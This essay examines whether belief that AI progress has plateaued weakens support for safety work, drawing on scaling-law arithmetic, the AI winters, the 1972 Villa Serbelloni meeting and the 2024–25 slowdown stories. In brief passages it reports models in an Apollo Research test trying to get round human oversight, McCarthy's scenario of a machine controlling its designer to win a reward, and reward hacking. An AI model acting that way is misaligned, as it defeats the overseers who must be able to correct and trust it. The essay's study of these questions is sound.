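# Belief in an AI plateau and support for safety spending, research and regulation

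## What is a capability plateau, and how could believing in one affect safety work?

A capability plateau is a lasting end, or near end, to improvement in what the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. A plateau story is a widely repeated public claim that AI progress has stalled or soon will. Such stories can spread while systems keep improving, and a real plateau could go unnoticed for a while. Neither idea is new. Disappointment with AI preceded the two "AI winters", periods of reduced funding and interest in research that historians usually date to about 1974–80 and 1987–93.

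Claims that AI has plateaued matter for safety because much safety work is preparation. Its advocates want governments and companies to prepare before AI systems exist that could, for example, help an attacker make a biological weapon or escape human control. Someone who hears that progress has stalled may well see less urgency in preparing. Whether people reason this way, and whether this affects budgets and laws, is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks, partly because people use "plateau" to mean several different things.

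### Three claims in one word

An AI plateau can mean that capability has hit a lasting ceiling, that progress is slower than expected, or that AI products disappoint the people who buy them or invest in them. Each can happen without the other two. For example, forecasters might expect an AI system that checks contracts to reach 80 out of 100 on a lawyers' test and go no further. If it does exactly that and law firms happily pay for it, capability has hit a ceiling, but nobody is surprised or disappointed. If the forecasters expected 90 by December and the system only gets to 80, but is still improving and selling well, then progress is just slower than expected. The product can also disappoint buyers even if it reaches 90 on schedule and keeps improving, because it invents a court case every week or so, a lawyer has to recheck all its work, and the firms cancel.

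Only a ceiling on what AI can do is a capability plateau in the strict sense, and AI could still succeed commercially after reaching one. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes a "Progress Stalls" scenario in which the best systems stay at about their 2025 level until 2030 while businesses keep finding new uses for them. Hobbs and colleagues could not rule out this scenario or AI that broadly surpasses people, but they used information only up to October 2025, before the rapid advances of 2026. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has a "Plateau" scenario in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful, narrow applications.

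AI progress can be slower than forecast without reaching a plateau, as it was in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the forecasting group's own scenario of very fast progress with what happened, and finds that measured progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The group had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Scores kept rising, to 81% by the end of the year, and OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. A reader who saw only the missed SWE-bench prediction could easily have mistaken slower progress for a plateau.

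A disappointing product is poor evidence about what the underlying model can do. In slides for the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products. His example is that an AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. A model can therefore score highly even if nobody wants the product built on it.

The three affect one another over time. Hobbs and colleagues point out that ever larger training runs need heavy investment, which depends on economic returns. If products disappoint investors for long enough, the next generation of models may arrive later or not at all.

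### Why steady progress can look like a stall

Much of the argument about ceilings turns on scaling laws, measured regularities that link a model's error to its size, its training data and the computation ("compute") its developers used. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the same one:

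$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

- $L$ is the loss, the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Lower is better.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data.
- $E$ is a floor: the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because natural text is partly unpredictable.
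- $A$ and $B$ are constants that set how much error comes from a model's limited size and from its limited training.
- $a$ and $b$ are exponents that set how fast those two errors shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published fit the data poorly. They implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the paper's two other methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart, refitted the curve and traced the problem mainly to rounding and to fitting software that had stopped too early. Their refitted values are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $a = 0.3478$ and $b = 0.3658$.

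Those values are enough to calculate how extra compute would change the loss, $L$. The table below starts from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so a hundred times the compute is enough to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data. The last column is $e^{-L}$, the probability that the model typically gives to the actual next token.

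| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss $L$ | Part of $L$ above the floor | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 | 0.157 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 1.89 | 0.069 | 15.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.85 | 0.030 | 15.8% |

Each hundredfold increase cuts the part of the loss above the floor to about 44% of what it was. This forms a straight line with no sign of a stall on a chart with logarithmic axes, where each step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. On an ordinary scale, the improvement looks feeble. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.09, and the second, which is a hundred times larger in absolute terms, lowers it by 0.04.

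Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) uses scaling measurements to make the sceptical case. In measurements from 2020, halving the total loss took about a million times the compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used around 70 times as much compute as the model before, which in most fields would be an alarming increase for one visible improvement. The essay concludes that scaling laws show "poor but predictable scaling". That seems right as a description of how much compute is needed for each improvement. It also means that progress can slow over time even if the scaling law still holds, simply because spending stops multiplying.

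It does not settle how much a small drop in error is worth, and the sceptical reading is weaker on this point. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two software engineers who use the same AI. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes per check. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so new models eventually make little difference to this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest job that the AI can finish with tolerable reliability, and keeps seeing gains.

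A little arithmetic shows how both can be right. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the task, then the number of steps it can complete with success rate $s$ is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that short tests can give an illusion of slowing progress. They derive a formula relating a model's accuracy per step to the length of task it can complete. At 99% accuracy per step, a model finishes a 69-step task half the time. At 99.5%, it finishes a 138-step task half the time. Someone who asks one-step questions would need a couple of hundred of them to notice one fewer error, while someone who delegates whole projects can hand over jobs twice as long. To test this, they gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then asked them to look up word after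 word and keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but many models became more error-prone once their own earlier mistakes were in front of them, though models that reason step by step before answering did not.

Users' own experience is a poor guide to whether AI has plateaued. In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay for TIME in early 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely noted that AI had gone from near-chance scores to beating experts on hard graduate-level science questions in about fifteen months. Few people ask a chatbot such questions, so most users would miss that progress, but they do notice simple mistakes such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

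A plateau is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues describe scaling laws as "consistent trends observed from past data, not immutable rules". *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts poorly for training runs much larger than those used to fit it, so there is good reason to distrust the bottom row of the table above. The formula also covers only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, much of developers' progress has come from rewarding correct reasoning and letting models compute for longer before they answer. The floor $E$ measures how unpredictable text is and isn't a limit on what AI can do.

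### What safety investment includes

Safety investment here means money, researchers' time, testing and legal duties meant to prevent serious harm from AI, whether that harm is happening now, as with large-scale fraud, or may be years off. It does not include general spending on AI.

Money for safety work comes from governments, charities and AI companies, and a funder can usually cut it within a year or so. Researchers' time depends partly on money, but a professor can change subjects on the same salary, and a new grant achieves little if nobody qualified wants the job. In company testing, the developer or outsiders check a model before and after its release. Lovely describes one such check by Apollo Research, an evaluation group, in which some models told to pursue a goal single-mindedly tried to get round human oversight. Laws make some of this work mandatory, such as testing a model or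 reporting an accident. Legislatures are slow to pass and repeal laws, so a law can stay in force after the opinions that led to it have changed.

Because different people control the four forms, a single story about a plateau could plausibly reduce one without affecting the others. For example, a charity's director might read that AI has stalled and decide against a grant in the same month that a parliament passes a bill, drafted two years earlier, that requires new testing.

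### From a story to a budget

Belief in a plateau may affect safety work through a series of steps. A person hears that AI progress is levelling off and believes it. They then expect dangerous AI to come later, or expect it to be less dangerous, which changes how much they worry and whether they support safety spending or regulation. Finally, someone with power over a budget or a law acts on these attitudes, either their own or their voters'.

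Believing in a plateau may not change people's support for safety work, and its effect depends a good deal on what they take "plateau" to mean. Someone who believes in a ceiling on AI capabilities could reasonably revise their estimates of when the danger will arrive and how large it will be, perhaps drastically. Some danger would remain even under a ceiling, because existing abilities keep spreading. Fogelson and colleagues argue that when harm comes from AI reaching a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through key steps towards a dangerous weapon, developers on small budgets may eventually reach that level too as hardware and methods improve.

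Slower-than-expected progress changes only when powerful AI arrives, and possibly not by much. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI went from automating all coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027. The group estimates that at 65% of that pace, this period would start less than a year later and run from late 2027 to mid-2029. If compute and staff also grew more slowly, it would start at most about a year and a half later and run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Disappointing products should change expectations least, though they could gradually slow progress by reducing investment. But people may not distinguish a real ceiling from slower progress or disappointing products, so a headline about falling AI shares could reassure a legislator as much as a real ceiling would.

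Surveys can show whether people who expect slower AI progress also worry less, and experiments can show whether hearing about a plateau changes what people expect. Funding records and laws show only the outcomes, which also have other causes. For example, a recession can cut safety budgets in the same year that plateau stories spread. Causation can also run the other way, since anyone who already opposes regulation has a reason to repeat the claim that AI has stalled.

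There are three competing predictions about how believing in a plateau affects safety work. The first is that people become complacent. They come to think the danger is distant or small, and do less about it than they otherwise would have. Lovely feared this when he warned that policymakers and the public might "tune out" progress that they could not see for themselves. People might expect less danger because they associate slower progress with less disruption, as in the "Slow Burn" scenario of the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*. Safety budgets could grow every year and still be held back by complacency, if they would have grown faster without belief in a plateau.

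Belief in a plateau could also redirect safety work without reducing the total effort. People who stop expecting much more powerful AI may turn to the harms of existing AI, such as fraud, biased decisions or invented legal citations. This shift would seem sensible to them, and if the plateau is real, they have a point.

The last prediction is that belief in a plateau has no effect, because attitudes to AI safety depend instead on trust in the companies, party loyalty, fear for one's job, or a frightening accident. Lovely reports a common view, among both supporters and opponents of regulation, that the US federal government will not impose binding safeguards without a major galvanising incident. If that is correct, belief in a plateau would do little to weaken federal law, since forecasts of progress never drove it. An average effect of zero could also hide opposing changes, if some people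 relax while others decide that slower progress finally leaves time to write good rules.

Complacency and redirection are easy to confuse because both reduce work on severe future dangers. Telling them apart requires figures for total safety investment, not only for that work.

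## What happened to safety concerns during the AI winters?

The AI winters are a weak test of whether belief in a plateau leads to complacency about safety, although they are the closest past example of a long period in which funders believed AI had stalled. Researchers had been warning about intelligent machines since at least the 1950s, but almost nobody had a budget for addressing the dangers, so there was very little to cut. In the best-documented case, a meeting in 1972, leading AI researchers listed the dangers of their work and then agreed to leave them for later. However, the first winter had not properly begun by then, and the most prominent person there wanted to wait largely because he expected AI to turn out well.

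### Warnings before the first winter

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave one of the clearest early warnings in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that a machine can do more than its makers put into it, citing a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Speed worried him at least as much as intelligence. If a machine acts faster than people can work out what it is doing, they may discover a mistake too late to switch it off. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

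Wiener argued that people's understanding of a machine has to keep up with its performance. On this view, a slowdown in AI is useful mainly because it gives people time to catch up. Some of his friends expected machines to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to guess and did not base his argument on a forecast.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British statistician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker, considered a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. An extract in Gizmodo includes his condition that the machine must be docile enough for people to keep it under control, which people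 who quote him often leave out.

In 1970 Good addressed the objection that such concerns were premature. The chance of getting such a machine soon might be small, he wrote, but the repercussions would be so enormous "that it is not too early to entertain the possibility". He wanted somebody to start an association to study the subject, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early arguments about catastrophic AI risk.

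### Ten men at Villa Serbelloni

Donald Michie, a close friend of Good's from Bletchley Park, directed the University of Edinburgh's machine intelligence department. From August 1970 he spent almost two years arranging a conference on the social side of his field with the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity. The foundation hosted it at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como from 11 to 15 June 1972. Most of what is known about the meeting comes from *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), which draws on the foundation's archives and Michie's papers.

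Five of the ten official participants came from universities: Michie, John McCarthy, Cordell Green of Stanford, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse and Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London. Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. The only outsider was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife Jean, a psychologist, also came. Michie insisted that she was a proper member of the conference, but the villa's director, William Olson, grouped her with the wives. Olson thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

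Green's unpublished outline of the discussion lists the group's fears. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control of systems too complex to understand. Automated networks running cities might disregard human values. Machines might help "political megalomaniacs", or give elected governments new ways to watch, persuade and coerce their citizens. The group also foresaw "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". Most of these fears would fit into a list of AI risks written today. The group also suggested some remedies, such as state control over access to large databases, and research on programs that could understand other programs.

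Michie handed out the same questionnaire on the first and last days. It asked when machines would approach the intelligence of an adult human, on a scale from five to fifty years, and when they would bring significant industrial benefits. It also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would atrophy, improve or stay the same, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual machine "take-over". Comparing the two rounds could have shown whether five days of talking about risks changed anybody's forecasts or worries, but Powell gives only the questions, with no answers from the villa. Michie later gave the same survey to 67 British and American computer scientists and published those results in the *Nature* paper *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973).

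His faith in forecasting seemed at odds with one of the papers he had circulated. In it, Richard Gregory, a psychologist and former Edinburgh colleague who did not attend, argued that important effects of technology often have origins that nobody notices. His example was the horse-drawn bus, which led builders to put poor housing in hard-to-drain valleys, where people fell ill. If Gregory was right, a forecast of when machines will match people is little help in predicting when the first harms will appear.

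At the end of the meeting, the group signed a joint conclusion and sent it to the foundation. They acknowledged "a wide range of increasingly important social consequences" of computing and automation. They committed to no action or further work, on the grounds that machine intelligence would need more time to develop "to any significant degree".

### Why McCarthy wanted to wait

McCarthy, who had helped found the field in the 1950s, gave his reasons beforehand. Margaret Boden writes in her history of AI that he refused to go to the villa because it was "too early to speculate". Powell shows that he did go, though she takes the quoted words from Boden. McCarthy's letter to Michie, dated 21 April 1972, is better evidence of what he thought. He ends it by wondering whether they would "just waste each other's time".

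McCarthy thought that programs could probably become more intelligent than humans in every way, and that a machine equal to a person would far surpass people with the next generation of computer. He did not know when this would happen, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing, and thought it might take five years or five hundred. He also described how a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button might find it easier to control the designer than to please him, a problem safety researchers still work on.

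He nevertheless argued that policy on human-level AI could wait, because by the time people knew how to build it, they would know much more about the consequences of different policies and could also ask the machine. He accepted that systems might be dangerous if they improved themselves in ways humans didn't understand, but said the existing ones were "too primitive" for that.

Powell attributes McCarthy's caution to his optimism about what AI would be able to do, and that seems mostly right. McCarthy expected AI to supply the answers, so he would have had a reason to wait however fast the field was moving. His remark about primitive systems gives a different reason, closer to what people say when they believe AI has plateaued, because it judges the danger by what machines can do at the moment. Rapid progress would have undermined only this second reason.

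### The Lighthill report

Michie had a more immediate problem in the months before the conference. The Science Research Council, the British government body that had helped fund his department, doubted that AI research was delivering what its advocates had promised. It commissioned a review from James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, who submitted it in 1972. The council published it in early 1973. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1973) described the review as a lay person's view after two months of reading, conversation and letters.

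Lighthill approved of AI as a tool for automating particular industrial tasks or for studying the brain. He disliked the work in between, on general-purpose robots and the basic research behind them, which he thought had achieved little. He objected partly on principle. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also finds that the council steered him at the outset, so the report was less independent than it appeared.

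One of Lighthill's technical complaints was about the "combinatorial explosion", which he said rapidly cancelled out the advantage of more powerful computers. If a program has $b$ options at each of $n$ steps, there are $b^n$ possible sequences to search. A computer that is $k$ times faster can therefore search only

$$\Delta n = \frac{\ln k}{\ln b}$$

steps further in the same time. With ten options per step, a computer a thousand times faster looks just three steps further ahead. Like the sceptical reading of scaling laws today, this is an argument that enormous increases in computing power buy small improvements.

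This argument holds only for programs that search without knowing much. In his *Nature* article, Michie called the combinatorial explosion the natural enemy of AI researchers and argued that stored knowledge lets a program skip most of the search. He borrowed a puzzle from McCarthy in which two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard and the solver tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. A program could try arrangements for a very long time. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same colour, so anyone who notices this can see at once that the task is impossible.

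The council sided with Lighthill. According to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, although he gives no figures. An online introduction to the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Some research continued, and large-scale support returned with Alvey, a national computing programme, after a review in September 1982.

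### From threats to benefits

Between April 1971 and June 1972, the purpose of Michie's conference changed. At first he described it to the Rockefeller Foundation entirely in terms of threats: unemployment, damage to people's image of their own intellect, and military dangers. He planned to call it a meeting on the social *responsibility* of the machine intelligence researcher. By the time it took place, the title referred to social *implications*, and Green's outline set the risks against a roughly equal list of benefits, including computer aids for artists and a "major (overwhelming) contribution" to science.

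Powell suggests that the threat to Michie's funding may have influenced this. The dates are consistent with her suggestion, since Agar cites correspondence between the council's chairman and Lighthill from September 1971. In February 1972 Michie wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". When he settled the final agenda, he knew the report was likely to move money away from his own research. But Powell offers this as an inference, and she also points to a wider trend of academics turning to industry as governments on both sides of the Atlantic spent less on basic research. A conference that included McCarthy would probably have discussed benefits even without the threat to Michie's funding.

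If Powell's suggestion is right, disappointment with AI can reduce attention to its risks without making anyone complacent. Nobody at the villa seems to have argued that AI was harmless because it had stalled. But scientists whose funders doubt that their field works have good reason to discuss its uses and less reason to discuss its dangers.

This could explain Michie's agenda much better than it explains the conclusion that all ten men signed. Seven of them worked for American universities, American companies or Mitsubishi, and the British research council did not control their budgets. They also signed months before the Lighthill report came out. Their reluctance to act probably had more to do with views like McCarthy's than with the report.

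### Michie's failed follow-ups

Michie was dissatisfied with the conclusion he had signed. In 1973 he asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study of the social implications of machine intelligence, with the Serbelloni group as advisers and extra experts on education and politics. The request was small, about eight times the £491.40 that, according to Agar, Lighthill charged for 39 days of work on his report. Balfour advised against it because there "seemed rather little support" among the others. Michie then tried to hold a second conference, at Spetsai in Greece, in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money and participants.

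He looked for help outside the field, inviting Michael Hurst, an Oxford fellow in history and politics, and Shirley Williams, a minister in the Labour government. In 1977 he raised the subject at a machine intelligence workshop in Leningrad, and sometime before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would cover it. By then his main correspondent on social questions was Balfour, the banker.

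It is unclear how much the winter contributed to these failures. Powell reports a lack of both money and interest, and a better-funded field might have been able to help fund a conference in Greece. But even before British funding collapsed, the other participants had shown little interest in more work. Michie's case also fits poorly with the idea that a winter makes researchers complacent. Lighthill's report probably hurt him more than anyone else in the group, yet he kept working on the risks for longer than any of the others.

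### Who went on worrying?

In 1976, in the middle of the first winter, the MIT computing professor Joseph Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the most famous attack on AI from inside computer science. He condemned AI researchers, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", for failing to question what their work did to humanity. Several of them wrote hostile reviews. Michie, who had put an earlier paper by Weizenbaum on the reading list for Villa Serbelloni, accused him of "demagogy".

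Weizenbaum's criticism applied even if AI advanced slowly, so scepticism about robots was no reason to postpone discussing it. In the paper on Michie's list, he had already argued that computers were changing people's image of themselves and that human questions needed human answers.

Some people studied the effects of advanced AI even though they believed it was a long way off. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues began *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973) by saying that machines were still "remote" from human-level intelligence. Because computer applications were already becoming more sophisticated and influential, they surveyed AI experts about future products, when these might arrive and whether they would be desirable.

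The timeline by lukeprog (Luke Muehlhauser) offers a rough check on whether new arguments about catastrophic risk became rarer during the winters. It has four entries from the 14 winter years, one of them a novel, and four from the other 24 years between 1956 and 1986. These counts show no sign of a drop, but they are very small, and Muehlhauser calls the list incomplete. He also included only new ideas, so the list leaves out people repeating earlier warnings.

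Writing a book or an essay about risk costs little, so it is the kind of safety work most likely to survive a winter. Research programmes and testing need regular funding, and there is little sign that either existed for AI safety in 1973. The winter may have prevented such work from starting, as it perhaps did with Michie's study, but that is much harder to establish than a cut to an existing budget.

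### The second winter and the 2009 panel

There is even less evidence for the winter of 1987–93, which followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Nobody seems to have gone through letters and grant applications from these years, as Powell did for 1972, to see whether AI researchers stopped discussing risks when funding ran out.

The surviving evidence is mostly the published arguments in the lukeprog timeline. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but that people had little choice except to build them, because a more capable civilisation could better survive plagues and asteroids. In 1991 a group of technology enthusiasts launched the extropians mailing list, where members later worked out many of the ideas behind modern AI safety. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor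 Vinge argued that people could not safely confine a machine that thought a million times faster than they did. So some people were still thinking hard about the danger during the second winter, but we can infer little from this about AI researchers in general.

A better view of mainstream opinion comes from a panel on the long-term future of AI that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up in 2008. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The page for AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 people, including Margaret Boden and Andrew Ng, who later became one of the best-known figures in machine learning. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) in 1975.

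The chairs chose the place partly for its symbolism, but they did not think AI was in the same position. Horvitz and Selman (2009) explained in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the biologists had to respond urgently to rapid discoveries, while AI's progress had been "relatively graceful" and its own scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. This is probably the clearest example before the 2020s of leading AI researchers connecting slow progress with low urgency.

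The pace of progress was only one of the panel's reasons for staying calm. The panel was also generally sceptical that machines designing better machines would produce an "intelligence explosion", and that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. Members with those doubts might have stayed calm even if progress had been faster.

Members of the panel still wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a more precise account of what an intelligence explosion would be. They also favoured work on defences against malicious software that used AI, before there was any evidence that criminals were building it. The group that examined long-term concerns wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges", which looks more like redirection than complacency. Horvitz (2014), in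 *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces that long-running project on AI's effects back to the panel.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a talk given about five years after the panel, Selman recalled a general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field were alarmist. Since then, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds, as progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason he gave was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. This is fairly good evidence that researchers' sense of urgency follows the progress they perceive, though it is one participant's recollection and he did not say how large the fraction was. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and public warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, all from 2014, may also have changed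 some minds.

### "Too far off" in a boom

Many other researchers kept saying that it was too early to worry. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. AI was advancing quickly at the time. A neural network had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and in 2016 a Google DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players.

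Someone can consistently believe that AI is moving fast and that it still has very far to go. If human-level AI were a hundred steps away, doubling the pace from one step a year to two would still leave fifty years. Ng's objection therefore did not depend on a plateau, and some researchers who see rapid progress today still call AGI too distant to worry about.

Safety research also became a recognised part of machine learning despite the objection. In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of questions that researchers could study with existing systems. One was how to stop a program from finding ways to collect its reward without doing its job, a simpler problem related to McCarthy's worry about the reward button. Such work is useful whether human-level AI is ten years away or a hundred, so researchers could take it up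 without first agreeing on timelines.

Ng and Selman had sat on the same panel in 2009 and then watched the same advances. Selman thought it was time for AI researchers to agree on building safeguards into their systems, while Ng still thought the danger was far off.

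## Did the slowdown stories of 2024 and 2025 weaken AI safety policy?

US federal AI safety policy weakened around the time of the 2024 and 2025 slowdown stories, but the stories probably had little to do with it. By late 2024 the government had a safety institute and a presidential order on AI risks, and several states were considering laws. Two plateau stories then spread within a year. In November 2024 journalists reported disappointing results at three leading AI companies, and in August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many of its users. Most of the federal retreat came before GPT-5, Republicans had promised part of it before either story, and the officials responsible often described AI as advancing quickly. After GPT-5, California and New York enacted laws on severe risks from frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The most likely exception is the sale of advanced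 chips to China, but the first big reversal in that policy also came before GPT-5's launch.

### The reports of November 2024

On 9 November 2024, four days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less than the company hoped. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), employees who tested Orion saw less improvement than they had from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Orion might not have been reliably better at coding than earlier models.

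Reuters and Bloomberg soon added to the story. In *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that results had plateaued from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of text. A Bloomberg article, republished by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant.

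All this concerned one way of improving models, and Hu and Tong also described the companies' alternative, letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, gave the example of a poker program that gained as much from 20 seconds of computation as from a 100,000-fold increase in its size and training. So the same article could support the view that AI progress had stalled or the view that developers had already found another way to continue it.

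People writing for policy readers disagreed about whether AI progress was slowing. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, a note from Georgetown University's law school, judged that the era of explosive AI growth might be ending. The Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* took the opposite view and discussed what the new methods meant for regulators. Many proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, so they may miss a model that gets much of its ability from computing for longer when it answers. The think tank therefore saw the trouble with pre-training as a reason to rewrite the rules rather than relax them.

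The slowdown story faded quickly. In December, as Garrison Lovely recalls in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an essay in his newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI announced a new reasoning model that raised scores on some of the hardest maths, programming and science tests by more than ten percentage points. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and technology shares lost about a trillion dollars in value. By the time the new administration had settled in, people worried much more about Chinese progress than about a stall.

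### GPT-5 disappoints

*Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* (Goldman, 2025) covered GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to a PhD-level expert and called it a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Financial Times defined as AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. The software that chose which version of the model should answer each question then malfunctioned. OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning and had to restore them after users protested. People posted screenshots of elementary mistakes, such as a mislabelled map of the United States.

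Within about two weeks, New Scientist, the New Yorker and the Financial Times had all published articles suggesting that AI progress was slowing or might be. The Financial Times article, *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025), quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned for years that people could lose control of AI. He compared the mood to the start of the AI winter in the 1980s, when investors pulled out.

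Investors did not rush to sell this time. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, was worth $4.4 trillion, close to its record. GPT-5 was also roughly on the existing trend by at least one widely used measure, so the story was as much about a bad launch and a badly chosen name as about capability.

### What David Sacks inferred from similar scores

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted "A best case scenario for AI?" on X (reproduced in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*). He attacked the forecast that one company's AI would start to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. The post does not mention GPT-5 by name or claim that AI has stalled.

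If that were under way, he reasoned, one model should be pulling ahead, but the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks". Companies kept overtaking one another, and their models were developing different strengths, such as coding or maths. He concluded that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of mass unemployment were "as overhyped as AGI itself". He argued that people still had to set the models' goals, supply context and check the output.

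This is reasonable evidence against a runaway lead at one company in August 2025. It is poor evidence about the speed of progress, because it compares companies with each other and not with their own earlier models. Suppose that the best models' time horizon (the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that they complete half the time) doubles every seven months, and that the second-best company is three months behind. The leader's advantage is then

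$$2^{3/7} \approx 1.35$$

so its model can handle tasks about a third longer, and the two look similar. A year later both companies' models can handle tasks about 3.3 times as long as before ($2^{12/7}$), yet the gap between them is still 1.35. Old tests make the scores look closer still. Lovely notes that GPT-4 scored 67% on a coding test called HumanEval and GPT-5 scored 93.4%, which leaves very little room for any rival to stand out.

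Sacks conceded much of this. "None of this is to gainsay the progress", he wrote, describing strong improvement in quality, usability and value for money at the top companies. He added that the race was highly dynamic, that the situation could change and that nothing guaranteed continued competition. The post as a whole describes fast progress shared among the top companies, though the phrase "overhyped as AGI itself" was better suited to a headline.

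He also thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power in which "Trust & Safety" becomes a tool of government censorship. Someone who fears that will probably oppose a strong safety regulator whether AI is speeding up or slowing down.

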